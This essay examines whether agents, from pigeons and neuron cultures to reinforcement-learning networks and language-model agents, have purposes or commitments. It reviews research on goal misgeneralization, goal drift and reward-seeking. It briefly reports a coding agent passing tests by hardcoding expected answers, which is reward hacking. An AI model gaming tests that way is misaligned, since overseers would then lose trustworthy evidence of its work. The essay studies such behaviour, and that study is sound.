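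Singh raised further problems the next year. An agent with a persistent goal must believe that the goal isn't yet true, so somebody who has just rung an alarm can't intend to have rung it, and therefore can't intentionally ring it twice in a row. Creel and colleagues reply that each action aims at a new outcome. A lumberjack's second stroke is meant to make a deeper cut than the first, and a second ring is meant to warn whoever is within earshot by then. Singh also noticed that, under the theory's other assumptions, a competent agent's persistent goal is bound to come true even if the agent does nothing about it. Creel and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that agents don't put things off for ever.

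Loosening the third condition would help Joe by letting him drop a goal once it demanded too much of him, as well as when it became impossible. But Singh points out that the rule would then be to intend something for as long as it is useful, which nobody would dispute and which makes intentions redundant. An agent that checks at every moment whether its goal is still useful could simply do whatever is most useful at that moment.

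His own solution is to fix the strength of a commitment at the start. Joe might decide that Mars is worth two years of effort. He then doesn't have to ask himself each morning whether to carry on. He reconsiders when he has put in well over two years, or has run out of cheap and safe enough ways to get there. This is a better definition because it lets people quit, but their original decision still affects how long they keep going.

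### Two targets and a noisy estimate

A small calculation shows what an agent can gain by sticking to a choice. An agent stands midway between two food sources, A and B, each ten steps away. A is worth 1 unit more than B. At every step the agent estimates A's advantage, with an error that is equally likely to be anywhere from −5 to 5 units. Its estimates therefore fall between −4 and 6, and 60% of them correctly favour A.

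One kind of agent chooses again at every step and walks towards whichever source looks better. Another chooses once and never reconsiders. A third keeps its choice unless a new estimate favours the other source by more than 4 units.

| Rule | Average number of steps | Chance of reaching A |
|---|---|---|
| Re-choose at every step | 48.3 | 98% |
| Choose once | 10 | 60% |
| Switch only for a margin above 4 | 12.5 | 95% |

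The agent that re-chooses takes about six steps towards A for every four towards B, so ten steps bring it only about two steps closer. Its average comes from the standard formula for a random walk,

steps = n ÷ (q − r) × (qⁿ − rⁿ) ÷ (qⁿ + rⁿ),

where n is the distance of 10, q is 0.6 and r is 0.4.

The agent with a margin starts towards A 60% of the time and then never turns round, because no estimate can favour B by more than 4. If it starts towards B, each of the next nine estimates has a 20% chance of turning it back, so it reaches B with probability 0.8⁹, or about 13%. It therefore reaches B in about 5% of runs (0.4 × 0.13).

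The agent that keeps re-choosing reaches the better source most often, because its wandering in effect averages many estimates. But compared with the margin rule, it takes about 36 more steps to raise its chance of reaching A by less than four percentage points. The extra steps are worthwhile only if the penalty per step is less than about 0.001 units. Never reconsidering beats the margin rule if the penalty is more than about 0.14 units.

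The margin also has to suit the noise. With no margin, the third agent would be the same as the first, and with a margin of 6 or more, no estimate could change its course.

### Bold and cautious agents

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman, Israel and Pollack turned the planning theory into a design for an artificial agent with limited time to think. A filter discards options that conflict with the agent's current plans, but an override keeps particularly important ones. Other researchers then tested when this kind of commitment helps an agent.

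Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared bold agents, which finished their current plan before considering another, with cautious agents, which reconsidered at every opportunity. The agents worked in Tileworld, a simulated grid with obstacles, where they scored points by moving tiles into holes that appeared and disappeared. When the grid changed slowly, the bold agents did better, because the cautious ones spent so much time thinking. When it changed quickly and planning took little time, the cautious agents could do better, because a bold agent would keep walking towards a hole that had disappeared and pass a new one on the way.

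That failure comes from ignoring evidence that a goal has become impossible. Even Cohen and Levesque's strict definition allows an agent to drop a goal for that reason. A bold agent did better if it could replan when its hole disappeared. It could then stay committed without walking to a hole that no longer existed.

Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the comparison in a richer version of Tileworld, where the agent could also stockpile tiles and had to keep itself fuelled. The experiment crossed 14 degrees of commitment with 11 rates of change and ran each combination 51 times. Here, the most committed agents scored higher on average than the least committed at every rate of change, though the difference was "not enormous".

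The benefit rose with the rate of change, peaked and then fell. In the slowest worlds, the agents usually had time to think, so saving time didn't help much (t = 1.1 for the difference). At twenty times that rate, the difference was clear (t = 7.0). In the fastest world, at sixty times the slowest rate, it had almost disappeared (t = 0.7), partly because both agents did badly and partly because each missed opportunity mattered more.

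Pollack's agents never did worse by being committed, but Kinny and Georgeff's sometimes did. The override may be part of the reason, since it let even a committed agent respond to something important. The computing power that deliberation takes also matters. Cariani accepts that an agent with effectively unlimited computing power for its task doesn't need a separate filter and can deliberate from scratch each time.

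For agents that do need one, Cariani suggests reopening a decision when an almost effortless check shows that a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect. For example, someone might book a trip to see a musical in New York, and then a favourite singer announces a concert at home. Recognising the singer takes no effort, so it can prompt the harder comparison of tickets, hotels and trains. A culture would likewise need a low-effort way to respond to major changes while ignoring minor ones.

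### Is commitment just better optimisation?

The agent with a margin did well because its rule suited its circumstances. One could describe its behaviour as optimisation with a penalty for switching, and argue that the word "commitment" adds nothing. One could also argue that an agent dithers because it plans only one step ahead, and that an agent that optimised over a longer period would not need to commit.

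Distance makes this objection stronger. The agents in the example ignored the remaining distance. Suppose each step reduces an agent's payoff by 0.2 units, and the agent re-chooses at every step but takes the remaining distance into account. After three steps towards B, it is seven steps from B and thirteen from A. It would lose 1.2 units by walking the six extra steps to A, which is more than A's advantage of 1, so B is now the better choice even for an agent with perfect estimates. Its position is enough to keep it on course, so it will look committed even though it decides afresh at every step.

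Bratman partly concedes the objection. He thinks practical rationality is ultimately about satisfying rational desires, and that plans have authority only because planning helps satisfy those desires. If committing to plans usually made people worse off by their own standards, he would have no argument for it.

The best reply is that a rule can be good because of its long-run results even if the agent doesn't calculate them when following it. The woman on her way to the theatre would favour the quartet if she compared the two again, but she goes to the theatre anyway. An objector can include the effort of thinking in the comparison, which makes the theatre the better choice. That is correct from the outside, but she couldn't have made that calculation without much of the same effort.

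A penalty for switching also explains only part of what an intention does. Many thermostats have one built in. A thermostat set to 20 degrees might turn the heating on at 19 and off at 21, so that it doesn't keep clicking on and off. At 20 degrees, whether the heating is on depends on whether the room last reached 19 or 21. This is persistence, but the thermostat doesn't look for another way to heat the room when the boiler fails, or rule out other actions that would get in the way. Bratman's intention to fly on Sunday led him to look for transport and to rule out the limousine.

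An unlimited optimiser would also have found the cab, by comparing every possible weekend in full. So the objection is right about why commitment is worth having, but it doesn't show that a committed system works in the same way as one that chooses afresh. Moving the agent back to the start after it has walked three steps towards B would distinguish the two. If it kept going only because of its position, it should now choose as it would have at the beginning and head for A 60% of the time. If it is committed to B, it should set off towards B again unless it has a strong reason not to.

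### Purpose as a pattern

The American psychologist Howard Rachlin agreed that purpose extends over time but denied that it requires an inner plan. In his view, which he called teleological behaviourism, a purpose is a pattern in what someone does over weeks or years. A transfer into a savings account could be part of saving for a house or of preparing to leave a marriage. Which one it is depends on everything else the person does before and after. Brain activity explains how the person makes the transfer, but Rachlin thought it a mistake to look there for the purpose.

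Rachlin's account has difficulty explaining purposes that end before they form a pattern of behaviour. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to save for a house and dies on Tuesday. Bratman can say that she intended to buy one, but Rachlin can point only to what she did on Monday. The bank's program that moves spare money into savings every night poses the opposite problem, because it can produce a regular pattern for decades without having a purpose.

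Rachlin could answer that the program's pattern is too narrow, since the program never turns down a holiday or looks for a better interest rate. This is a good answer, but it raises the question of what unites the saver's actions. They have little in common except that each makes sense for someone who wants a house, and the obvious explanation is that she wants one and acts on that desire. Rachlin seems right that a pattern over time is the best evidence of purpose, but the purpose may still be more than the pattern.

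Rachlin's approach led to a 1995 experiment in which he and Eric Siegel gave pigeons a choice between pecking one key for a small reward soon and another for a larger reward later. When a single peck decided the reward, the birds preferred the small one. The researchers then required 30 pecks on either key before the peck that counted, and the pigeons took the larger reward more often. They could have switched keys at any point, but they tended to stay with the one they had started on. Rachlin called this soft commitment. The run of pecks had helped keep the birds from switching to the small reward, and he saw no need to suppose that they had planned it.

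Among the accounts that require persistence, Rachlin's is the easiest for a Pong culture to satisfy. Over twenty minutes, its firing formed a pattern in which rallies got longer. But the pattern involved only one kind of response in one situation, and it seems to have disappeared by the next session. Unlike the pigeons, the culture also had nothing to resist, because nothing in Pong drew it towards a different end.

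### Changing ends

In *On Purposeful Systems* (1972), the management theorist Russell Ackoff and the psychologist Fred Emery reserved the word "purposeful" for systems that can change their ends while conditions stay the same. A thermostat only maintains a state. A more capable system can try different means until it reaches a goal. Ackoff's example of a system with several goals is a computer that can play either draughts or noughts and crosses. It tries to win whichever game it is playing, but an outside instruction determines the game. A purposeful system chooses its ends as well as its means, and people are the most familiar example.

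Commitment requires the ability to give up an end, because a system is committed to an end only if it keeps that end when it could have dropped it. A thermostat never abandons its setting, but it isn't committed to that setting, because it couldn't abandon it.

The phrase "constant conditions" is ambiguous, however. If the conditions include everything inside the system, a deterministic system can never change its ends under constant conditions, and that might exclude people. If they include only the surroundings, a faulty thermostat whose setting jumped about at random would count as changing its ends.

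This problem affects cultures because their responses drift even when their surroundings don't change. A culture that drifted from hitting the ball to missing it wouldn't have chosen a new end. Ackoff and Emery's standard is more plausible if it requires the system to change its ends for a reason, such as learning that pursuing the old one requires giving up too much. That didn't happen in Pong, where the researchers fixed the consequences of hits and misses throughout, so the cultures would count at most as seeking a goal.

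### Does this leave out animals?

Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* starts from the claim that "We are planning creatures", and his theory concerns agents who fill in partial plans over days and coordinate them with other people's. Passing a devaluation test does not show that a rat plans in this way. If purpose required everything in Bratman's account, the rat would have none, and a human infant might have none either.

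Bratman isn't committed to this conclusion, since he is describing what planning adds to agents like us and not what every purpose needs. Someone who does make planning a condition of purpose could consistently accept that purposes are rare. But they would also have to say that a cat waiting for an hour beside a mouse hole has no purpose in waiting, which is hard to accept.

A weaker requirement would be that the cat's end outlasts distractions and influences what the cat does next, even if it has no schedule. Siegel and Rachlin's pigeons might meet this requirement too, but it comes close to Nagel's persistence, which a thermostat has. It would be better to treat commitment as a matter of degree than as a condition for having a purpose, with the saver near the top of the scale and the rat some way below her.

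### Testing a culture for persistence

Pong is a poor test of any degree of commitment. A culture has no choice of ends, and each rally is over within seconds, so keeping an end and choosing it again would look the same. Cohen and Levesque's definition also fits the game awkwardly. A culture that has just hit the ball can only have a persistent goal of hitting it again, and predictable input is a condition to maintain, like the fuel level in Pollack's Tileworld, rather than something to achieve once and then drop.

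A suitable task would have two targets. Suppose a culture's firing moves a marker left or right along a track, and pulses signal the marker's position. One target is five steps to the left of the start, the other is five steps to the right, and the track continues beyond both. Reaching either target brings a predictable burst of the same length. The interface stays fixed. The culture must have learned to reach each target from both sides before the test begins.

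- *Interruption.* After the marker has moved three steps towards a target, the researchers stop the pulses for a second and put it back at the start. This removes any advantage of being closer. In some runs they put the marker beyond the chosen target instead, so that reaching it requires the opposite movement. A culture that was merely still firing "left" would then move away from its target.
- *Competing stimulus.* As the run resumes, the culture receives a signal that, in training, meant a slightly longer burst at the other target. The same signal has to attract the culture at the start of a fresh run, or else ignoring it shows nothing. A signal for a much longer burst should still be able to change its course, since a system that nothing can redirect is stuck rather than committed.
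- *Delay.* The researchers lengthen the gap from one second to a minute. Neurons can go on firing for a while after their input stops, and a short gap might measure only that.

The main measure would be how often the culture returns to the target it was approaching before an interruption. A preference for one side could look like commitment, because a culture that goes left on 70% of runs will choose the same side in two unrelated runs 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Researchers would need about 60 interrupted runs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true return rate of 75% from that baseline. Slow drift would also make neighbouring runs match more often, so they should compare interrupted runs with pairs of completed runs the same time apart. If the culture is committed to a target, matches should be more common after interruptions than after completed runs, because a culture that has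 reached its target has no unfinished aim to return to.

This may be too hard for present cultures, given how they did in the grid task. A culture that can't reliably reach either target can't show that it is sticking to one.

A culture that did pass might still be only a biological switch, which stays where it was last set. The researchers could check by closing the target the culture was heading for, using a signal that in earlier training had meant no burst would come from that side. A switch would keep sending the marker there, but a culture committed to a goal in Cohen and Levesque's sense should give up that target and, if it still has any use for a burst, go to the other one.

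## Do trained artificial systems have purposes?

Some trained networks plan how to reach an end state and then act on the plan, which no one has shown cultured neurons doing. But a network's training method doesn't reveal whether it plans or which end it pursues. Language-model agents can work for a long time towards an end that someone gives them, but there is much less evidence that they have ends of their own.

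Trained artificial systems are easier to study than cultures because researchers can examine their internal workings directly. An artificial neural network is a program made of simple units joined by connections, and the strength of each connection, called its weight, is a number in a file. Researchers can record every unit's activity, change that activity, and rerun the network from the same point.

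### What reward does to a network

A network that plays a game takes in the state of the game and gives a probability for each possible move. The simplest case has one weight, θ, and two moves. Suppose the network moves right with probability p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−θ)), and θ starts at 0, so p is 0.5. After each move, a common kind of reinforcement learning changes the weight by the rule

θ ← θ + α × R × (slope of ln P(move) as θ changes),

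where R is the reward and α sets the size of the change. For a move to the right, the slope is 1 − p. If α and R are both 1, the first rewarded move to the right raises θ to 0.5 and p to 0.62, and the second raises them to 0.88 and 0.71. A move that brings no reward changes nothing. Large networks have millions or billions of weights, and the rule adjusts all of them.

R appears only in the rule that changes the weights. The network never receives R unless the designers also supply it as an input, and the trained network will keep playing if someone deletes the rule.

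Alex Turner thinks many researchers overlook this when they say that a trained system is trying to maximise reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he asks what a system would do if it had to choose between getting the reward without completing the task and completing the task without getting the reward. Only a system that reliably takes the reward counts as a "reward optimizer".

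His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever produced the behaviour, such as recognising and gripping rubbish. If the robot later discovers that the button changes its weights, it has no obvious motive to press it. It may even have a reason not to, since pressing it could turn the robot into one that no longer tidies up.

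Turner argues that training a system for high reward need not produce a system that wants reward. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, yet it didn't produce people whose main aim is to have as many as possible. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies it. If a robot gets a reward only at its goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours approaching red objects as strongly as it favours seeking reward.

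Some theorems show that certain learning methods end up maximising reward, but Turner points out that their conditions fail in the real world. For example, they require the system to try every possible action, and a robot that tried each one even once would soon destroy itself.

Turner's argument shows that a system's aim can differ from its reward, but not that it always does. He accepts that if someone eats pizza because they expect it to be rewarding, the experience may strengthen that motive. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about reward before they are trained with rewards, so they may already have reward-seeking tendencies that the later training could strengthen. Turner left this possibility open in 2022. He has since said that reward-seeking is more likely than he had thought, though he still doesn't expect it to emerge from ordinary training. A network could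 also learn a procedure for predicting reward and planning how to get it, even if the rule that trained it does neither.

A coding agent may pass a test by writing the expected answers into its program, but this cheating doesn't show whether the agent has a purpose. It might be trying to raise its score, or it might only have learned that such programs are an acceptable way to complete the task.

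The same distinction applies to people. In slides on reward in natural agents, de Font Reaulx points out that theorists want reward to be both a simple signal that updates behaviour and the thing an agent is trying to achieve. In Pong, the predictable pulses after a hit might update the neurons' behaviour without being something the neurons are trying to achieve.

### Competent at the wrong thing

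In experiments published in 2022, some networks pursued something other than what their trainers had rewarded. In *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning*, Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network on CoinRun, a game in which the player jumps over obstacles and gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the network still cleared the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

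In another of their games, the player collects keys to open chests, and is rewarded only for opening chests. Keys were scarce during training, so it made sense to pick up every key. When keys were plentiful, the network kept collecting them long after it had enough for all the chests.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, published the same year, Shah, Varma and colleagues described an agent that was supposed to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. It trained alongside an expert and learned to follow that expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the new partner, although its input included the penalties it was receiving. This fits Turner's argument well, because the agent had information about its reward and didn't act on it.

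These networks kept their skills. The CoinRun player, for example, still avoided the obstacles. But it is less clear that reaching the end of the level was its goal. It might only have learned to keep moving right and jump when something is in the way. One way to check would be to put the end of the level on the left. If the player turned round, there would be better reason to call reaching the end its goal.

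### Finding a plan inside a network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looks for a plan inside a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The network was "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no simulator of the game for trying out moves. It carried an internal state from one move to the next and updated it three times before each move. After training on 250 million moves, it played better if the researchers gave it extra time at the start. This looks like planning, but Bush and colleagues wanted to rule out that the network had only learned complicated reactions.

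They counted the network as planning if it formed sequences of future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and used them to guide its behaviour. They looked for evidence of this in three steps.

1. *Reading the plan.* They trained probes, small separate programs that predict something from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would step onto it later and from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off it, and which way. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that the network stored for that square in one layer. These probes did far better than probes that saw the board itself, so the information had to be in the network already.
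2. *Watching it form.* Put together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, several at a time. In some puzzles, the network seemed to start on a short route, find it blocked and replace it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player wait for five moves, the predictions became more accurate while it waited.
3. *Changing it.* They made 400 levels with a short route and a long one. In half of them the choice was between routes for the player, and in the other half between routes for a box. The network normally took the short route. The researchers then altered its internal activity, adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one.

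The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers also added random patterns of similar strength.

| Layer of the network | Player's route: probe's pattern | Player's route: random pattern | Box's route: probe's pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
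| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the network acts on what the probes read. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the rest of the decoded plan also switches to the long route, which suggests that they weren't just forcing individual moves. However, they added the "never" patterns at every step, so the network had little chance to return to its original plan. The evidence that it evaluates plans also comes mostly from individual examples. They found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether ordinary networks learn to plan in ordinary environments.

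The result matters for cultured neurons because the way a system learned doesn't alone show what it is like inside. A lever-presser that stores only one number, the past value of pressing, can't look ahead. But the Sokoban network also learned from rewards, and it learned to plan without anyone building in a planner. CoinRun likewise shows that knowing what brought a reward isn't enough to tell what a system pursues.

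So even if pulses after hits and misses trained a culture, it might have learned more than habits. But that possibility is no reason to think it learned more, and twenty minutes of Pong offers far less opportunity to develop a planner than 250 million moves.

Planning also doesn't show that an end matters to the planner. The researchers changed the network's route to the targets, but not the value of reaching them. A devaluation test would have to give the network information that solving the puzzle was now bad, in a form it could use without retraining, and ordinary Sokoban provides no way to do that.

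### A measure of goal-directedness

In many systems, behaviour is easier to observe than a plan is to find. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose a score for how well a goal predicts behaviour. Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1.

A goal alone doesn't make a prediction, because a mouse might want cheese and be bad at finding it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider mice of every level of competence. At each level, they use the most random behaviour that would still get that much cheese, so as not to assume anything else about the mouse. This gives the probability of an action as

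P(action) = e^(β × value of action) ÷ (sum of the same expression over all actions),

where β stands for competence. When β is 0, the mouse chooses at random, and as β rises it goes to the cheese more reliably. The score is how much better the best of these predictions does than guessing:

score = highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln P(action) − ln(1 ÷ number of actions)].

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β is ln 2, or about 0.69, because that also predicts 80%:

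2 ÷ (2 + 0.5) = 0.8.

The average of ln P(action) is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing would give ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is 0.19. Other mice would score as follows:

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The last mouse scores as high as the perfect one because always avoiding cheese is just as predictable, although the mouse's β is negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such scores a minus sign. Scores add up over several decisions, so a longer task can provide more evidence.

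They tried the measure on a simulated agent that has to reach a square without falling off a cliff. The score fell as they made more of the agent's moves random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge limits to their measure. To calculate it, they need to run other behaviours in the same environment, so a recording isn't enough. They also have to choose what the goal might be about, and a system may have a goal that nobody thought to test. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest score if its supposed goal is to perform those very actions, so there is no point in scoring a language model on the text it produces.

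The score also applies only to the conditions in which it is measured. The CoinRun player would seem to be aiming for the coin in its training levels. Likewise, a rat that presses a lever from habit could score the same as one that wants the food, until someone devalues the food.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, add some awkward cases. If there is no cheese in the maze, nothing the mouse does can affect whether it gets any, so a mouse searching hard for cheese scores zero, just like one wandering about. The same problem arises with the person searching her house for keys that aren't there. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that the score measures evidence, and that a low score doesn't show that a goal is absent. That is a good reply, but it means the measure can't rule out purpose.

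Another case involves two mice. If each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, a model of one mouse in a fixed environment no longer works, and the calculations needed instead soon become unmanageable.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a network will help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is a weak argument against Bush and colleagues' method. Two networks can do the same thing with their units in a different order, which makes raw weights hard to compare. Bush and colleagues read the activity of a single network while it played, then checked their reading by changing that activity.

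### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A language model is a network trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions. It becomes an agent when software lets it take actions and gives it the results.

A failed task doesn't show whether a model lacked the ability or didn't fully use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by testing each skill on its own and estimating how well the model should do if it used all of them. Their score is

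(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its skills − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's skills should allow 17 cm, and its towers average 16 cm, it scores 0.5. A model with poor skills can still score 1 if it does as well as those skills allow.

Most of the eight models tested in March and April 2025 didn't fully use their abilities. The models could measure a block any number of times, and taking several measurements helped because each was slightly inaccurate. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a building task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but then took only one.

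The models ranked in a fairly consistent order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something general about a model. But a model with a low score may still have goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that its developers may have trained it to keep answers short, which could conflict with careful measuring. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. They left out models that reason at length before acting, because those models often made up the environment's replies.

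*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that reasons before acting, as it tried to reach a goal square in a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without the door, the key was useless. The model still usually reached the goal, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it may have learned from text about games that keys are worth having. The key-collecting network of 2022 had a similar weakness but acquired it in a different way.

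They also trained probes to reconstruct the model's map of the grid. The maps were blurry but usually put the agent and the goal near their true positions. On average, about 58% of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct on the reconstructed map. This supports the view that an agent can go the wrong way because it is wrong about where things are, while still trying to reach the goal.

Probes predicted the model's next move 42% of the time before it had reasoned and 66% of the time afterwards. They predicted the next five moves about 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The model therefore seems to have some information about later moves, but this is much weaker evidence of a plan than Bush and colleagues found in Sokoban.

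A more important difference is that Arghal and colleagues couldn't reliably control the model's behaviour by changing what the probes had read. Changing a single layer had no effect at the positions where the probes worked. Changing every layer at once affected the model's moves, but only at certain other positions in the text. The model contains information about the goal, but how it uses that information is still unclear.

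### Drift and incoherence

An agent that starts out pursuing a goal may not stick to it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal, then either introduced competing goals or had them first pursue a different goal as a means to the original one. All the agents tended to drift more in long tasks that required them to adapt, and when something in the environment pushed them towards another goal. Some drifted much more than others. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up that builds on the same code, also concludes that pressure from an agent's context can undermine its goals.

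An agent may have a good reason to drop a goal, but Arike and colleagues found signs that the agents were increasingly copying patterns from earlier in the text. An agent that has bought one kind of share fifty times as a means to an end might keep buying it after the reason has gone, which would be closer to a habit than to changing its mind.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in the same way each time or in different ways. They gave models the same problem at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

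error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. An archer whose arrows all land to the left of the target has a lot of bias, while one whose arrows land all around it has a lot of variance. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

The models included Claude Sonnet 4, two reasoning models from OpenAI and the Qwen3 family. Their errors were more incoherent on problems where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those problems also tended to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem. Longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally successful. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as incoherent or more so on the hardest.

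Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause accidents through unpredictable mistakes than by consistently pursuing the wrong goal. Their measure provides only limited support for this. In the coding tasks, they recorded which tests a model's program passed. If a model passes a single test with probability p, then

- the error is 1 − p;
- bias² is (1 − p)²;
- the variance is p × (1 − p);
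- the incoherence is p × (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p) = p.

So a model whose pass rate rises from 50% to 90% also goes from 50% to 90% incoherent on that test. A model that fails every time counts as perfectly coherent, even if it writes thirty completely different programs. Failures can therefore count as "coherent" without the model pursuing a goal. This doesn't explain away the comparison between long and short attempts, where success rates were similar.

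A system that fails incoherently may still have a purpose. An archer whose arrows land all around the target may be trying hard to hit it. Hägele and colleagues also used tasks with clear right answers and didn't think their models had learned from badly chosen rewards. They worry that consistent errors would dominate if the training objective were wrong, which is when a system would be most likely to learn an unintended goal.

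### Long tasks

Drift and incoherence haven't stopped agents from completing much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

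An agent that can do a day or two of a skilled person's work has to keep track of what it has done, notice mistakes and choose steps that will help only later. This is good evidence that such agents do more than react to their immediate input. It is also a reason not to assume that the agents tested for drift in 2025 are typical of newer ones.

But the hours measure how long a person would take, and the agent may need far fewer. More importantly, someone else sets each task and decides what counts as finishing it. If the instructions remain in the text the agent reads, it could work out what they require again at every step, without retaining anything between steps. Researchers could test whether it was committed to its goal by removing the instructions halfway through, leaving the unfinished work, and offering an equally easy alternative. Even if the agent continued the original task, it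 would only have kept a goal it had been given.

### The case for and against

The case for attributing purposes to current agents is strongest for goals within a task. The Sokoban network forms plans and acts on them, and GPT-OSS-20B fetches a key when it needs to open a door. Language-model agents can also change what they do without retraining. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash performed worse when Everitt and colleagues told it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother".

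This is a little like devaluing a rat's food, but discouraging words might reduce effort directly. A better test would give an agent a task that leads to a certain outcome, then let it discover from a separate document that the outcome is harmful. The document shouldn't mention the task or contain an instruction to stop. If the agent stopped anyway, but carried on when the document described a different outcome as harmful, it would have combined what it knew about its actions with what it had learned about their result. A rat must do the same to pass the devaluation test.

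One argument against attributing purposes to language models is that they learned to predict text written by people who have purposes, so they may only be producing what such a person would write. This is a good reason to distrust what a model writes about its own aims, but a weaker reason to doubt that its actions have a purpose. If an agent chooses each action because of the result it predicts, and chooses differently when the prediction changes, it is acting for an outcome even if it learned to do so by imitating people.

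Another argument is that these ends last only as long as a prompt. If the next user asks for a tax return instead of a tower, the agent will work just as readily on that. People also take on tasks for others, but an employee usually has ends of her own that explain why she does the work and when she would refuse. Training gives a language model some general tendencies, such as being helpful, that could explain its behaviour in the same way. But these might instead be fixed ways of responding, like the CoinRun player's tendency to run right. On the view that only living things with needs can have goals, even a consistent tendency to help wouldn't be enough, because the agent's continued existence doesn't depend on whether it succeeds.

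Apart from that last objection, experiments could greatly strengthen the case that an agent has ends of its own. Researchers would look for an end that influences what the agent does across unrelated tasks, when nobody has mentioned it. The agent should find other ways to pursue it when the usual one is blocked, and sometimes give up part of an assigned task for it. The model's behaviour with the useless key fits a little of this description, since it sometimes went out of its way to get the key. But a habit of going towards keys would look the same, and Arghal and colleagues didn't test whether the model would stop if it learned that keys were bad.

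## Can purpose be attributed to non-human systems at all?

Some attributions of purpose seem to be true, because they describe something about how a system works inside. A sceptic could disagree, even about a culture that learned, stopped responding once the outcome lost its value, and went back to its target after an interruption. On the sceptic's view, the culture's purpose is only a convenient summary of what the cells do, since physics and chemistry already account for every pulse. The sceptic is right that a purpose isn't an extra ingredient alongside the chemistry, but an attribution of purpose doesn't have to refer to an extra ingredient to be true. Whether a particular attribution is true also depends on exactly which system it is about, and people arguing over Pong have often left that vague.

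### The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance is to predict from its material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance is to assume that it will do what its designers built it to do, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. The intentional stance is to treat it as an agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants.

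One of Dennett's examples is a chess computer. Nobody could realistically predict its next move from the voltages in its circuits, but a good player can often do so by assuming that it wants to win and will choose a strong move. For Dennett, this success justifies saying that the computer wants to win. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, likewise summarise his view as holding that talk of goals is justified only if it helps predict and explain, and doesn't commit anyone to purposes intrinsic to the system.

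Attributing a purpose to a system has to improve on simpler descriptions of it. Saying that a rock wants to reach the bottom of a hill predicts nothing more than "rocks roll downhill" does. The gain is small for a thermostat too, because "it turns the heating on below 19 degrees" is as short and accurate as any description of what it wants. The gain is large for the woman saving for a house, because a record of her past movements would hardly help anyone predict which bank she will choose when interest rates change.

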